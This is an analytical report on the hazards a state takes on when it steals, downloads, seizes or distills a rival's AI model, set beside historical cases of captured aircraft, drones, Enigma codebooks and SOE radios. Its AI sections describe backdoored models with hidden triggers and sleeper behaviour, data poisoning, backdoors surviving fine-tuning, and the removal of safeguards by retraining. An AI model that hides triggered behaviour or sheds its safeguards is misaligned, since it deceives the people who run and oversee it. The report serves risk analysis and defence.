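# Risks for states that capture and run an adversary's AI model

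## What it means to capture and run an AI model

Armies have long used captured enemy equipment, and states can now capture AI models too. A state can steal a rival's model, download it, seize a machine that carries it, or train an imitation on the model's answers. The state may gain a great deal of ability for little money, but it also takes on a system whose history it does not know. The model may contain hidden behavior or false information, reveal that a foreign state is running it, or fail in ways that only its maker would recognize. In this report, the maker is the company or state that trained the model, and the captor is the state that obtains it without the maker's cooperation and runs it.

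### Weights and what it takes to run them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of calculations and turns the result back into text. The layout of those calculations is the model's architecture. Two models with the same architecture can behave differently because their weights differ. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts little by little until the model's outputs fit the training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a set of files that can easily be copied.

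To run a model from its weights, the captor needs chips with enough memory to hold them and enough speed to do the arithmetic. It also needs serving software, which loads the weights, runs the calculations in the right order and handles requests. The hardware requirement has fallen a long way. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how capable models can run on consumer devices thanks to quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and similar techniques. The largest models still need racks of specialized chips. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state such as Russia has the computing infrastructure to sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price, but serving a few ministries would take much less computing power.

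Most working systems also have instructions and tools. The instructions are a standing text, placed before each request, that sets out the model's role and the format of its answers. Tools are programs the model can call on to search files, run code or contact other computers. They make any fault more serious because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a bad output can become an action before a human reviewer intervenes. Makers usually put filters around the model as well. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a document from the American AI company Anthropic, the company's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader classifiers around it, which are programs that block certain requests. A thief who took only the weights file would have the model at the core of both products, but not the instructions,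 tools or filters used with it.

A state can run a captured model without understanding how it works. Mechanics can take a captured engine apart and work out what each piece does, but a model's weights aren't divided into labelled parts, because nobody designed them one by one. Working out what a group of weights does is a research field of its own, called interpretability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that interpretability methods have seen little use in production systems. Makers therefore learn much of what they know about a model by testing it. The captor has to do the same, without the maker's test results.

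### Four routes to an adversary's model

Theft yields the most because the thief gets the complete model, possibly one that the maker has not released. Banerjee sees the greatest value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. The thief can break in over a network or go through an employee. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research program on hidden behavior in models, notes that insiders already have legitimate access and don't need the elaborate intrusion an outsider would. Many of the model's safeguards come with the weights, but they offer the maker little protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary could remove them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case of a model complying with every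 request.

The thief still lacks the training data, documentation and test results, unless it stole those too. Banerjee argues that weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the maker built the model. He makes an exception for a model trained on its maker's internal documents, since the thief could ask the model about them. He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the maker's methods.

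A state can get an open-weight model without a break-in, because the maker publishes the weights for anyone to download. Meta reported in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed one billion downloads. The state gets the weights, software to run them and whatever documentation the maker chose to publish. It can run the model without an account, and the maker has no log of its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training data and training code are usually missing. Llama, for instance, comes with code for running the model but not for training it. Outside researchers can examine the same weights and may find flaws in them. The maker knows before release that adversaries will run the model, whereas a victim of theft may never have considered that possibility.

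A state can also seize a device that carries a model, such as a drone, laptop or server. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists physical access alongside hacking as a way to take weights. A model in the field is likely to be small, compressed and built for one job, but the device may hold the serving software, instructions and sensor links that someone who stole only the weights would have to reconstruct. The training data and test records stay with the developer. The weights may be encrypted or, if proposals like the one in *AI Security Priorities* succeed, stored in hardware designed to protect them.

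Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights, by training another model on its answers. The captor opens accounts with the maker or goes through intermediaries, asks a very large number of questions, and uses the answers as training examples. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful when it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology.

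A copy trained on a model's answers lacks whatever those answers did not show. Anthropic displays summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full reasoning, partly to prevent it from being copied. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that copies are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign laboratories can pass them on to military and intelligence users. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes such transfers as already under way in China. Anthropic sells the models being copied and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but its technical point is sound, because training on answers about programming gives a copy little reason to learn when to refuse. The captor knows its copy better than a thief knows a stolen model, because it chose the starting model and can read every training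 example. Anything hidden in the original's weights can reach the copy only through the answers.

### Backdoors and poisoned data in a stolen model

An intelligence service might steal a model and use it to summarize its officers' reports, without knowing that the maker has trained the model to leave out ship movements whenever a report contains a certain code word. This omission is a backdoor, which is behavior hidden in a model that appears only when a particular input or situation occurs, and the code word is its trigger.

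The service tests the model on a thousand old reports, none of which contains the code word. The summaries are good, so the service starts using the model. Months later, the maker's intelligence officers put the word into documents they expect the service to collect, and the model begins leaving ships out of its summaries. Backdoored behavior that stays dormant through testing and appears in real use is called sleeper behavior. More testing of the same kind would not have helped much, because the service would have had to guess the word. It could instead use trigger inversion, which starts with a suspicious behavior and searches for the input that would cause it, but it would need some idea of which behavior to suspect.

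The maker could have built the backdoor by data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the model learns something harmful or false. Here the examples would be invented reports paired with summaries that omit the ships if the report contains the code word and are complete otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both patterns. Outsiders can also poison data if they can get text into a maker's training data, so a stolen model may carry a backdoor that its maker does not know about.

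Suppose the service now fine-tunes the model on 5,000 of its own reports, with summaries by experienced officers, to teach it the house style. This changes the weights and improves the summaries. But none of the 5,000 reports contains the code word, so the new training does nothing to correct the omission, and experiments have shown that hidden behavior can survive even retraining meant to remove it. Fine-tuning also gives the adversary another way to influence the model, because any documents it planted among the 5,000 become training data.

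### Four hazards for the captor

The most dramatic hazard is behavior that the maker hid in the model, and its likelihood depends heavily on how the captor obtained the model. A thief who steals a commercial model gets the same weights that serve the maker's paying customers. A backdoor in those weights would have to stay inactive for all the customers but activate for the captor, and the maker would have to have planted it before the theft. The maker avoids these difficulties with a decoy model, or with a model inside a drone that it expects to lose. Running the model on the captor's own machines gives only partial protection. *AI security policy* (ekr, 2026), a working draft on AI and computer security, rates locally run models as somewhat safer than hosted ones, which require users to send their data to the provider, but adds that local models may still behave maliciously if untrusted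 parties trained them.

False information that the maker planted needs no trigger. The model gives everyone who asks the wrong range for a missile, or the wrong commander for a brigade, in the same tone as its correct answers. In the intelligence service's case, the error might appear as a line of background in a summary. Officers can catch it only where they already know the truth, and they would rely on the model most where they don't. The maker's own users would also receive the false answer unless the maker kept a separate version for them.

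A third danger is that the maker learns of the capture through the model itself. Makers can train a model to show an identifying behavior or work a distinctive pattern into its weights. Banerjee gives the example of a secret passphrase, a harmless kind of backdoor, which the maker types into a suspect service to see whether the model responds as only its own would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that making such marks survive later changes to the model remains an open problem. The maker also has to reach the model, or at least see its output. It can do neither if the model is a summarizer on a closed network, but a model with tools that contact outside computers could in principle send the signal itself. Distillation is the most exposed way to capture a model, because every question goes to the maker's own servers and shows what the captor wants to know. Exposure can also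 do diplomatic harm, and Banerjee expects states to keep a stolen American model out of public view for that reason.

Unintended faults and misunderstandings are probably the most common hazard. As ekr stresses, models can misbehave and do serious damage with no adversary involved. The captor may introduce more faults by writing instructions that suit the model badly or by compressing the weights too far. It also misses the repairs that a maker can roll out to everyone who uses a hosted model. For example, the stolen summarizer might leave out the last pages of long reports, a weakness the maker's testers had recorded and worked around. Some accidental weaknesses, called natural trojans, work like backdoors that nobody planted, with an odd phrase reliably setting off bad behavior.

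These hazards can look alike to the captor. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, paraphrases Anthropic's distinction between misbehavior that someone engineered, including by data poisoning, and misbehavior that emerged naturally. Anthropic also distinguishes misbehavior that occurs across a broad range of inputs from misbehavior that occurs only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. If an officer notices that ships are missing from a summary, the cause could be a backdoor or a weakness with long reports. The maker's records might show which, but the captor does not have them. It could throw away a sound model out of suspicion, or keep a compromised one because the innocent explanation seemed more likely.

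### The public record on weight theft

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that any state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft by anyone up to December 2025, and none of the known incidents of 2026 is a confirmed case either. In April, a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, criminals broke into Fireworks, which provides AI infrastructure to other companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses, but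 does not make clear exactly what was taken or link the thieves to any state. Prosecutors and companies have also pursued employees over AI trade secrets, in cases collected in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, but trade secrets can be much less than a finished model.

The lack of a visible copy is weak evidence that a model hasn't been stolen, because a successful thief has good reason to keep the theft secret. The Washington Times (2024) reported a secondhand story about a security official at an AI laboratory who was unconcerned because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI were baffled that anyone expected thieves to reveal what they had taken.

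The defenses do not rule out theft either. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a study of weight security with a five-level scale that the industry still uses. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below level 3, which Mehta describes as possibly adequate against criminals but inadequate against highly skilled state hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That objection is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own August report, which says that its protections do not cover state attackers with novel techniques and that no frontier developer meets that standard. In the same report, Anthropic predicts that the temptation to steal weights will grow. According to ai.rud.is,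 theft becomes more attractive because stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation make other ways of extracting a model's abilities more expensive.

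## Captured aircraft: the Akutan Zero, American-flown MiGs and drones in Ukraine

There is no confirmed case of a state running a stolen frontier model, so evidence about what happens to captors has to come from other machines. Aircraft are a good starting point because air forces tested captured ones and later released many of the results. These captors usually had the whole aircraft, skilled people to study it and strong reasons to understand it correctly. In most cases, the original owner had set no trap.

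### The Akutan Zero

The Mitsubishi Zero was the Japanese navy's main fighter in the Second World War, and early in the Pacific War it could outmaneuver any Allied fighter. On June 4, 1942, gunfire cut an oil line in a Zero attacking the American base at Dutch Harbor, Alaska. Its 19-year-old pilot, Tadayoshi Koga, tried to land on nearby Akutan Island, where a Japanese submarine was waiting to pick up downed airmen. He came down on grass that covered a bog. The wheels dug in, the aircraft flipped onto its back and Koga died. In the usual account, the two pilots flying with him had orders to destroy any Zero that came down in enemy territory, but held their fire in case he was alive. Japanese researchers have not confirmed that such an order existed, but either way, nobody had prepared the aircraft for capture.

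An American patrol plane spotted the wreck on July 10. It took three salvage parties to get the Zero out of the mud, and Navy mechanics in San Diego then straightened its tail, wingtips and canopy and repaired its landing gear. The U.S. War Department published the military's first findings in *The New Mitsubishi-Nagoya Zero Fighter* (1942), based on the wreck alone, more than five weeks before anyone flew the plane. Wrecks of Zeros shot down at Pearl Harbor had already shown that the type had no armor or self-sealing fuel tanks, but they revealed little about how it flew.

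Lieutenant Commander Eddie Sanders first flew the repaired Zero on September 20 and had made 24 flights by October 15. In an interview reproduced in CAF Utah Wing's *Koga's Zero*, he recalled that the first flight exposed weaknesses. Above about 200 knots the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft, became so stiff that rolling was slow and took great force. The plane also rolled left much more easily than right. When the pilot pushed the nose down sharply, the engine cut out because its float-type carburetor stopped supplying fuel. American pilots could therefore escape by pushing over into a steep dive, which would stop the engine of any Zero that followed, and then rolling hard right at about 200 knots. Sanders said the Navy radioed this advice to the fleet after his first flight and soon heard back that it worked.

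Kenneth Walsh, a Marine pilot, used the maneuver on April 1, 1943, when a Zero got behind him over the Russell Islands. He dived and rolled right, and the Zero's tracers passed beneath his plane. He told the same interviewer that without the briefings he would probably have rolled left and been shot down. Most pilots got the lesson in a simpler form, from a ten-page summary of the tests that the Army circulated in December 1942. *Never attempt to dog fight the Zero* (Ford, 2019) republishes the summary. In it, the Army told pilots never to dogfight a Zero, never to maneuver with one below 300 miles per hour unless directly behind it, and never to follow one in a slow climb.

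### How much the tests mattered

Masatake Okumiya, a Japanese officer aboard Koga's carrier, later wrote that the loss of this one aircraft was "no less serious" than Japan's defeat at Midway. Historians have since questioned this, mainly because American pilots were already learning to fight the Zero. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies* (2014) describes how John Thach, a Navy squadron commander, used matchsticks on his kitchen table in 1941 to work out formations against a fighter he knew only from intelligence reports. He used the resulting tactic, the Thach Weave, at Midway in June 1942, before anyone found Koga's plane.

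Many of those reports came from China, where the American airman Claire Chennault had warned of the Zero's performance. *Debunking the myth* (Lane, 2011) recounts that analysts in Washington dismissed his warnings as "arrant nonsense". According to Lane, Chennault had also recommended diving at full power and rolling right, the escape that Sanders later worked out. Lane's source for this is a book published in 1961, so hindsight may have influenced its account of the advice. But Frederick Trapnell, who also test-flew the captured Zero, said in October 1942 that the general impression of the plane was "exactly as originally created by intelligence".

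Lane also rejects the popular story that the captured Zero shaped the Grumman Hellcat, the fighter that later outclassed it. The Hellcat prototype first flew on June 26, 1942, two weeks before the patrol plane spotted the wreck. The tests probably had a more modest effect, which was to turn scattered warnings into a specific instruction, with a speed and a direction, that a frightened pilot could remember. They also settled an argument, because analysts who had dismissed reports from China could not easily dismiss tests of an actual Zero in San Diego.

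### Where the tests misled

Sanders told an interviewer that the repaired Zero was "about 98 percent" as good as an original, which may have been too high. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum gives the maximum speed from the tests as 326 miles per hour, at 16,000 feet. Dunn (2004), in *ZERO-SEN Model 21 Performance*, concluded from the Navy's fuller test report that a Zero in Japanese hands could probably reach about 345 miles per hour.

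Part of the difference came from the repairs. The cockpit canopy and wheel-well covers no longer fitted flush, and the Americans had added a coat of non-reflective paint. According to the Navy's report, the original was probably somewhat faster. The way the testers ran the engine seems to have mattered more. Pilots could get extra power for short periods by raising the boost, the pressure of the air entering the engine. The testers normally stopped at 35 inches of mercury. They went to 38 only briefly, because the engine ran rough and they were afraid of losing the aircraft. The automatic fuel-mixture control did not work, so pilots had to adjust the mixture by hand.

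The error affected comparisons with American aircraft. The test report rated the Grumman Wildcat, the Navy's standard fighter at the time, as faster than the Zero at low level. LeRoy Simpler, whose squadron had fought Zeros from Guadalcanal in Wildcats, called that "flat wrong", and a report based on interviews with forty other pilots also found the Zero faster. The Zeros over Guadalcanal were usually slowed by external fuel tanks, so the combat reports if anything understate the difference. The evidence that the tests understated the Zero's speed is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure. Dunn's 345 rests on the memory of the Japanese ace Saburo Sakai and on a 1944 American calculation, and speeds that pilots read off their instruments during a chase are rough evidence.

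Another captured Zero gave far worse results. Mechanics in China had rebuilt it from damaged aircraft, and American pilots there measured a top speed of only 289 miles per hour. Its engine could reach only 2,075 of its rated 2,500 revolutions per minute. Dunn calls the data "completely bogus". The plane still climbed faster than the American P-40K that flew against it.

Both sets of tests were better at revealing weaknesses than performance limits. The carburetor and ailerons were part of the design, so testing one aircraft was enough to show their effects. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that pilots who flew a later model of the Zero at a conference in Maryland in October 1944 again found it dangerous at low speed. Measured top speed, however, depended on how well the captor had repaired the aircraft and how hard it was willing to run the engine. The captor of an AI model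 has one advantage, because exact copies of the weights are identical, whereas two Zeros could differ. But if the captor sets the model up badly, the test results will reflect that setup, and it might conclude that the model is weaker than it is.

### Flying MiGs without the maker

In 1968 the United States tested a Soviet-built MiG-21 at a secret site in Nevada under the code name Have Doughnut. The aircraft was on loan from Israel, which had obtained it when an Iraqi pilot defected. The National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut* describes a film of the findings, and Richelson (2013) has collected declassified documents on the MiGs flown at the site. Pilots compared the MiG with several American types and wrote advice for each. The Aviationist's *Declassified documents of MiG fighter jets testing activity at Area 51* (2013) summarizes the results. The F-4 Phantom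 accelerated and climbed better, but the MiG could turn more sharply at any given speed, up to the structural limit of the aircraft. The test pilots advised F-100, F-105 and F-111 pilots to avoid maneuvering against it altogether. They advised an F-104 pilot who was losing a fight to escape by accelerating past Mach 0.98, just under the speed of sound, below 15,000 feet.

Pilots could read all this in a report, but they also needed to get used to the sight of a MiG. The Air Force therefore set up Constant Peg, a secret program in which American pilots flew MiG-17s, MiG-21s and MiG-23s against their colleagues from a desert airfield near Tonopah, Nevada. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red Eagles Over Nevada*, Gaillard Peck, one of the program's founders, calls it the next step after Have Doughnut. The squadron, known as the Red Eagles, flew more than 15,000 sorties before the program ended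 in 1988.

The Red Eagles had no manuals for the aircraft, although some of them tried to write one. They had no steady supply of spare parts, so they had to refurbish old ones or pay high prices for new ones. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG*, the MiGs typically arrived in poor condition and needed long repairs before they could fly, and few available people knew how to maintain Soviet aircraft. The squadron's mechanics had to develop their own techniques, and its pilots learned from one another. One pilot has described memorizing the angle of the nose as the wheels left the ground on his first takeoff, because he would need roughly the same angle for landing. He then tried turns, approaches to a stall and aerobatics. On the early flights, a more experienced MiG pilot followed in an American trainer, and mock combat began on the second flight.

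Three members of the squadron died. Navy Lieutenant Hugh Brown was flying a MiG-17 on August 23, 1979 when it went into a spin (a stalled, rotating descent). MiGFlug's *Red Stars Over the Nevada Desert* attributes his death to a second spin that began too low for him to eject. Air Force Captain Mark Postai died on October 21, 1982 in the crash of a MiG-23, which the museum lists as an aircraft accident. Air Force Magazine (2007) describes the MiG-23 as unstable and difficult to fly, and John Manclark, a former commander of the squadron, told the magazine that his pilots "were scared of them", but this does not establish what caused Postai's crash. Technical Sergeant Rey Hernandez died in an accident on the ground. Lieutenant General Robert Bond also died in Nevada, in 1984. Unconfirmed reports have long said he was flying a MiG, but an Air Force spokeswoman told the magazine only that he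 was "not connected to" Constant Peg and would not say more.

The Red Eagles' pilots typically had 2,000 to 3,000 hours of flying experience, according to MiGFlug. Yet Air Force Magazine reports that their accident rate was higher than the rate for the Air Force's American-built aircraft. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the MiGs, which were dangerous because they were old, awkward to handle and maintained with improvised methods. A manufacturer learns how its aircraft spins by deliberately spinning prototypes at a safe height, and it can build another if it loses one. The Red Eagles could not replace their small fleet, so they had good reason to avoid the conditions they most needed to understand. A state that captures an AI model can experiment more freely, because it can copy the weights first and damage as many copies as it likes. But it still has to think of the right experiments,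 and models also have accidental weaknesses that ordinary use may not reveal.

For visiting pilots, the flights were mainly practice at staying calm. A former F-15 pilot, in Hush-Kit's *My fight with secret MiGs* (2020), recalls crews going out in ones and twos to meet the MiGs over Tonopah. General Hawk Carlisle, who served in the squadron, describes the usual sequence in the US Air Force's *Air Force declassifies elite aggressor program*. A pilot first watched the MiG and studied how it flew, then fought it one on one, and finally met several at once. It is hard to say how much this improved results in combat, because the Air Force was also reforming its training in other ways after a poor showing over North Vietnam. Flying the MiGs taught the Americans what the aircraft could do, but without Soviet pilots they had to find out by other means how an enemy would choose to use it.

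### The Tu-4 and the cost of not knowing why

The Soviet Union wanted to copy a captured aircraft, not just fly it as the United States did. In 1944 three repairable American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union interned the aircraft because it was not yet at war with Japan. It had no comparable modern bomber, so Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, used another for test flights and training, and kept the third intact for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew on May 19, 1947, and Soviet factories built 847.

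The Soviet engineers copying the B-29 had the aircraft but not the calculations behind its design. They also couldn't get aluminum sheet in the exact thicknesses, because American manufacturers rolled it to fractions of an inch and Soviet mills worked in millimeters. Thicker sheet added weight and thinner sheet lost strength, so the engineers chose substitutes throughout the airframe and accepted smaller safety margins than Soviet rules normally required. The prototype was less than one percent heavier than the B-29.

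Elsewhere the Soviet engineers copied very closely. Tupolev resisted suppliers who wanted to use Soviet equipment that was already in production, and was sometimes better than the American version. Each change had to go through a long approval process. Leonid Kerber, Tupolev's deputy, remembered needing a high-ranking general's permission to fit Soviet parachutes. In popular retellings, the engineers even copied a hole that an American worker had drilled by mistake, but this may be legend.

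Soviet designers copied most of the B-29 exactly, partly because they didn't fully understand it and partly because Stalin wanted an exact copy quickly and nobody wanted to explain to him why a changed part had failed. The main exceptions were the engines, the guns, the radio and the equipment that identified an aircraft to its own side. Soviet designers had been developing their own line of engines since the 1930s, starting from an American engine built under license, so they knew how their engine worked and didn't need to copy the B-29's. Where they lacked that kind of knowledge, copying was the cautious choice because it kept the aircraft working, but it would also have kept any fault that nobody recognized.

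A state that steals a model together with its standing instructions could be in a similar position. Suppose the instructions contain an odd sentence about ignoring a certain kind of file. It might be a leftover from an old project, a fix for a known fault or something planted. The captor can delete the sentence and rerun its tests, but good results would only show that the tests did not depend on it, so many engineers would leave it in.

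### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine recover large numbers of each other's drones, and Russian forces fly some of those they capture. Lenta.ru's *Украинские дроны «Баба Яга» перепрошили и выпустили против ВСУ* (2026), a Russian news report, relays a war correspondent's account of technicians who replace the control software on heavy Ukrainian drones and send them back against Ukrainian troops. In August 2026 the Russian state outlet RT, in *Боец Ворон* (2026), put the number of restored Vampire drones at more than 170 over a year and a half. The exact number is a wartime claim, but the practice is well supported, since the Ukrainian side describes something similar. 24 Канал's *Росія може використовувати захоплені українські дрони для провокацій у Європі* (2026) cites the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov as confirming that Russian forces collect surviving drones.

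In 2025, reports began to circulate that some of these drones carry malware. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* describes complaints from Russians who were reprogramming small attack drones brought down by jamming. They said they had found viruses that harmed their computers and could reveal the position of a drone's new operator. Vikram Mittal, a defense writer for Forbes, treated the malware as a new Ukrainian tactic. UAS Vision's *Ukraine’s Trojan Horse Drones Expose Russian Operators After Capture* shows that the evidence was a social media video and an accompanying Reddit post. The post listed burned-out USB ports, blocked reflashing and drones that Ukraine could take over or use to locate the operator. DroneLife sorts these effects into basic, intermediate and advanced versions of the malware, which makes them sound better established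 than they are.

Some of the effects are easier to believe than others. A technician normally reflashes a drone by connecting it to a computer with a cable, so hostile code on the drone could reach the computer. Blocking new software is an ordinary way to protect electronics and doesn't require a virus. Revealing an operator's position is harder because the drone would have to record or transmit it, and Ukrainian forces would have to receive the signal while it was still useful. There appears to be no public case in which they found and struck a Russian crew this way. It is also unclear how many drones carry such code, or whether a central program or a few inventive workshops produce it.

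If RT's figure is even roughly right, the malware has not stopped Russia from reusing Ukrainian drones, although the complaints concerned small attack drones and the Vampire is a heavy bomber. Rumors of malware could still help Ukraine, because a technician who suspects a virus has to set aside a separate computer, inspect every drone and perhaps throw some away, whether or not they are infected. Russian forces may be forcing similar caution on Ukraine. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* relays a report from a Telegram channel about bomb disposal that Russian forces have wired explosives to the satellite terminals on their own drones.

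The closest case to a captured AI model is that of the Hornet, an American-made AI strike drone that Ukraine flies against Russian supply lines. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had taken one apart but lacked the software that made it work. On December 6, 2026, however, Russian state media reported a claim by Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone center, that specialists had broken into the Hornet's "brains". According to his account in Миронов (2026), *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, they connected the system to a flight simulator and made it fly missions, find targets and destroy them until they fully understood how it worked. He also said that they had gained access to data libraries and communication protocols used by the Ukrainian army.

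The two reports could both be true if Russia later captured a more complete Hornet, but the only public support for the second is Kuzyakin's statement. The method he describes is sensible, because a drone in a simulator can't crash and engineers can cut off its radio. But they would see only how it behaves in the scenes they thought to build, and would miss a backdoor triggered by, say, particular coordinates or a recognition signal on a friendly vehicle.

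## Captured and compromised communications: Enigma, the SOE radios and Crypto AG

American pilots could learn the same lessons from Koga's Zero whether or not Japan knew they had it. Captured communications equipment is different, because the enemy goes on using the same system and can change it as soon as it suspects a loss. A captured radio also connects the captor to the enemy's headquarters, so it can carry a warning there. In the Second World War, the British kept one such capture secret with great success, but in another case they ignored warnings that came in over their own captured radios. During the Cold War, the CIA and West German intelligence didn't need to capture machines, because they sold foreign governments cipher machines whose messages they could already read.

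### Enigma and the captured submarines

The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. When an operator pressed a key, current passed through a set of wired rotors and lit up a different letter, and the rotors moved so that the next press would follow another path. A recipient whose machine had the same starting settings could type in the scrambled letters and read the original. The Germans assumed that an enemy would eventually capture a machine, so they relied on the settings to keep messages secret. These changed every day and came from secret books.

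By 1940 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, could read many German air force and army messages. They had made little progress with the navy's messages because the navy had a more complicated way of telling recipients how to position the rotors. They needed the navy's codebooks. To get them, Ian Fleming, a naval intelligence officer, proposed crashing a captured German bomber in the English Channel and overpowering the crew of the boat that came to the rescue, but the British never carried out the plan.

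On May 9, 1941, the escorts of a convoy south of Iceland forced the German submarine U-110 to the surface with depth charges. Its crew abandoned it, expecting it to sink, but it stayed afloat long enough for a boarding party from the destroyer Bulldog, led by Sub-Lieutenant David Balme, to take an intact Enigma machine and many documents. The documents included the book that submarines used to shorten their signals and the special settings for officers' messages. In June the British took more code books from the Lauenburg, a converted trawler that reported the weather. They had targeted weather ships because these carried naval ciphers and were much easier to catch than submarines. That summer Bletchley Park began reading naval messages quickly enough for the Admiralty to steer convoys away from danger.

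The daily settings in the captured books soon expired, but the codebreakers could also use the books to work out the procedures behind the settings. That knowledge stayed useful as long as Germany kept the procedures, and the German navy could have replaced the procedures if it had learned of the capture. The British saw how damaging a change could be in February 1942, when the navy gave its Atlantic submarines a machine with a fourth rotor and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for most of the year.

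U-110 sank under tow on May 10, which helped to keep its capture secret because nobody in port could see it. British sailors had hurried the 32 survivors below decks, so few of them knew that a boarding party had gone aboard. The Royal Navy also sank the Lauenburg after taking the books. When the British found a ship through Enigma, they often sent a reconnaissance plane over it before attacking, so that the crew would think the plane had found them. German officers investigated their losses several times and concluded each time that the cipher was sound.

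The U.S. Navy took a greater risk on June 4, 1944, when a task group under Captain Daniel Gallery captured U-505 off West Africa. Gallery's men kept the submarine from sinking and towed it 2,500 nautical miles to Bermuda. One of its crew had died. According to the Griffin Museum of Science and Industry's *The hunt intensifies*, the other 58 spent several weeks in Bermuda while the Americans prepared a camp at Ruston, Louisiana. There, according to the National WWII Museum, the Americans held them in an isolated section, although the Geneva Convention entitled them to write home and receive Red Cross care. Hickman, a writer on military history, adds that the Americans told Germany the men had died in battle, and that Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, briefly considered court-martialing Gallery. King had a point, because the Allies were already reading submarine messages. The captured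 codebooks could only speed up that work, whereas news of the tow could have led Germany to replace its whole cipher system in the month of the Normandy landings.

A state with a stolen AI model would lose less from discovery than the Enigma codebreakers would have, because the weights keep working after the maker learns of the theft. But the captor may also study the model to find blind spots in the maker's military systems, if those run on the same weights. That advantage lasts only while the theft stays secret, because the maker can retrain or replace its model, much as Germany could have replaced its code books. Each office that uses the model makes the theft harder to keep secret.

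### The security check

The Special Operations Executive (SOE) was the British organization that sent agents into occupied Europe to carry out sabotage and arm resistance groups. In November 1941 it parachuted the saboteur Thijs Taconis and his radio operator, Hubert Lauwers, into the Netherlands. An informer led the Germans to Lauwers. They arrested him on March 6, 1942, and caught Taconis three days later. Hermann Giskes, who ran counterintelligence in the Netherlands for the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, now had a British radio, its code and its operator. He pressed Lauwers to keep transmitting. The Germans called the resulting operation the Englandspiel, or England Game.

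SOE had prepared for this. Before an agent left England, he and his headquarters agreed on a deliberate mistake, called a security check, that he would make in every message. In the usual account, Lauwers had to get every sixteenth letter wrong. He put in the mistakes before enciphering the message and sending it in Morse code, and staff in London looked for them after deciphering it. If they found the mistakes, they could assume that the agent was free, but if those letters were correct, the enemy had probably written the message or forced the agent to write it.

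The alarm was therefore the absence of the check. A German who had the radio and the code but did not know about the check would send a correct message, which would set off the alarm. An agent under guard could do the same by omitting the check, without adding a signal that an expert beside him might notice.

According to Englandspiel.eu, the Germans knew about security checks from Willem van der Reyden, a captured agent of the British foreign intelligence service MI6, who had also told them about codes and test questions. They asked Lauwers for his security check. In old messages that the Germans had found, some of his deliberate mistakes happened to fall in the word "stop", and he convinced them that misspelling this word was the check. He then transmitted with the false check and without the real one. The Independent reports that he was confident London would notice. Instead, London told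 him to prepare for another agent, who landed on March 27 and was immediately captured.

MI6 had just handled the same kind of warning correctly. TracesOfWar's *England game* recounts that when the Germans made van der Reyden transmit, he left out his security check as agreed, and MI6 broke off contact. The Germans had captured him only weeks before Lauwers, in the same country, and Giskes was the opponent both times. The warning method was sound, but SOE failed in how it read the messages.

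### Why London discounted the warning

Many accounts blame an SOE officer named Blizard, who saw that the security check was missing and dismissed it. The history blog heroespath suggests that the poor quality of the radio traffic was a deeper cause. Operators worked in a hurry while German direction-finding vans searched for them. They dropped dots in Morse and miscopied figures from code books, and SOE taught its staff to overlook small irregularities. Because the check was a deliberate mistake, its absence could easily be just another operator error.

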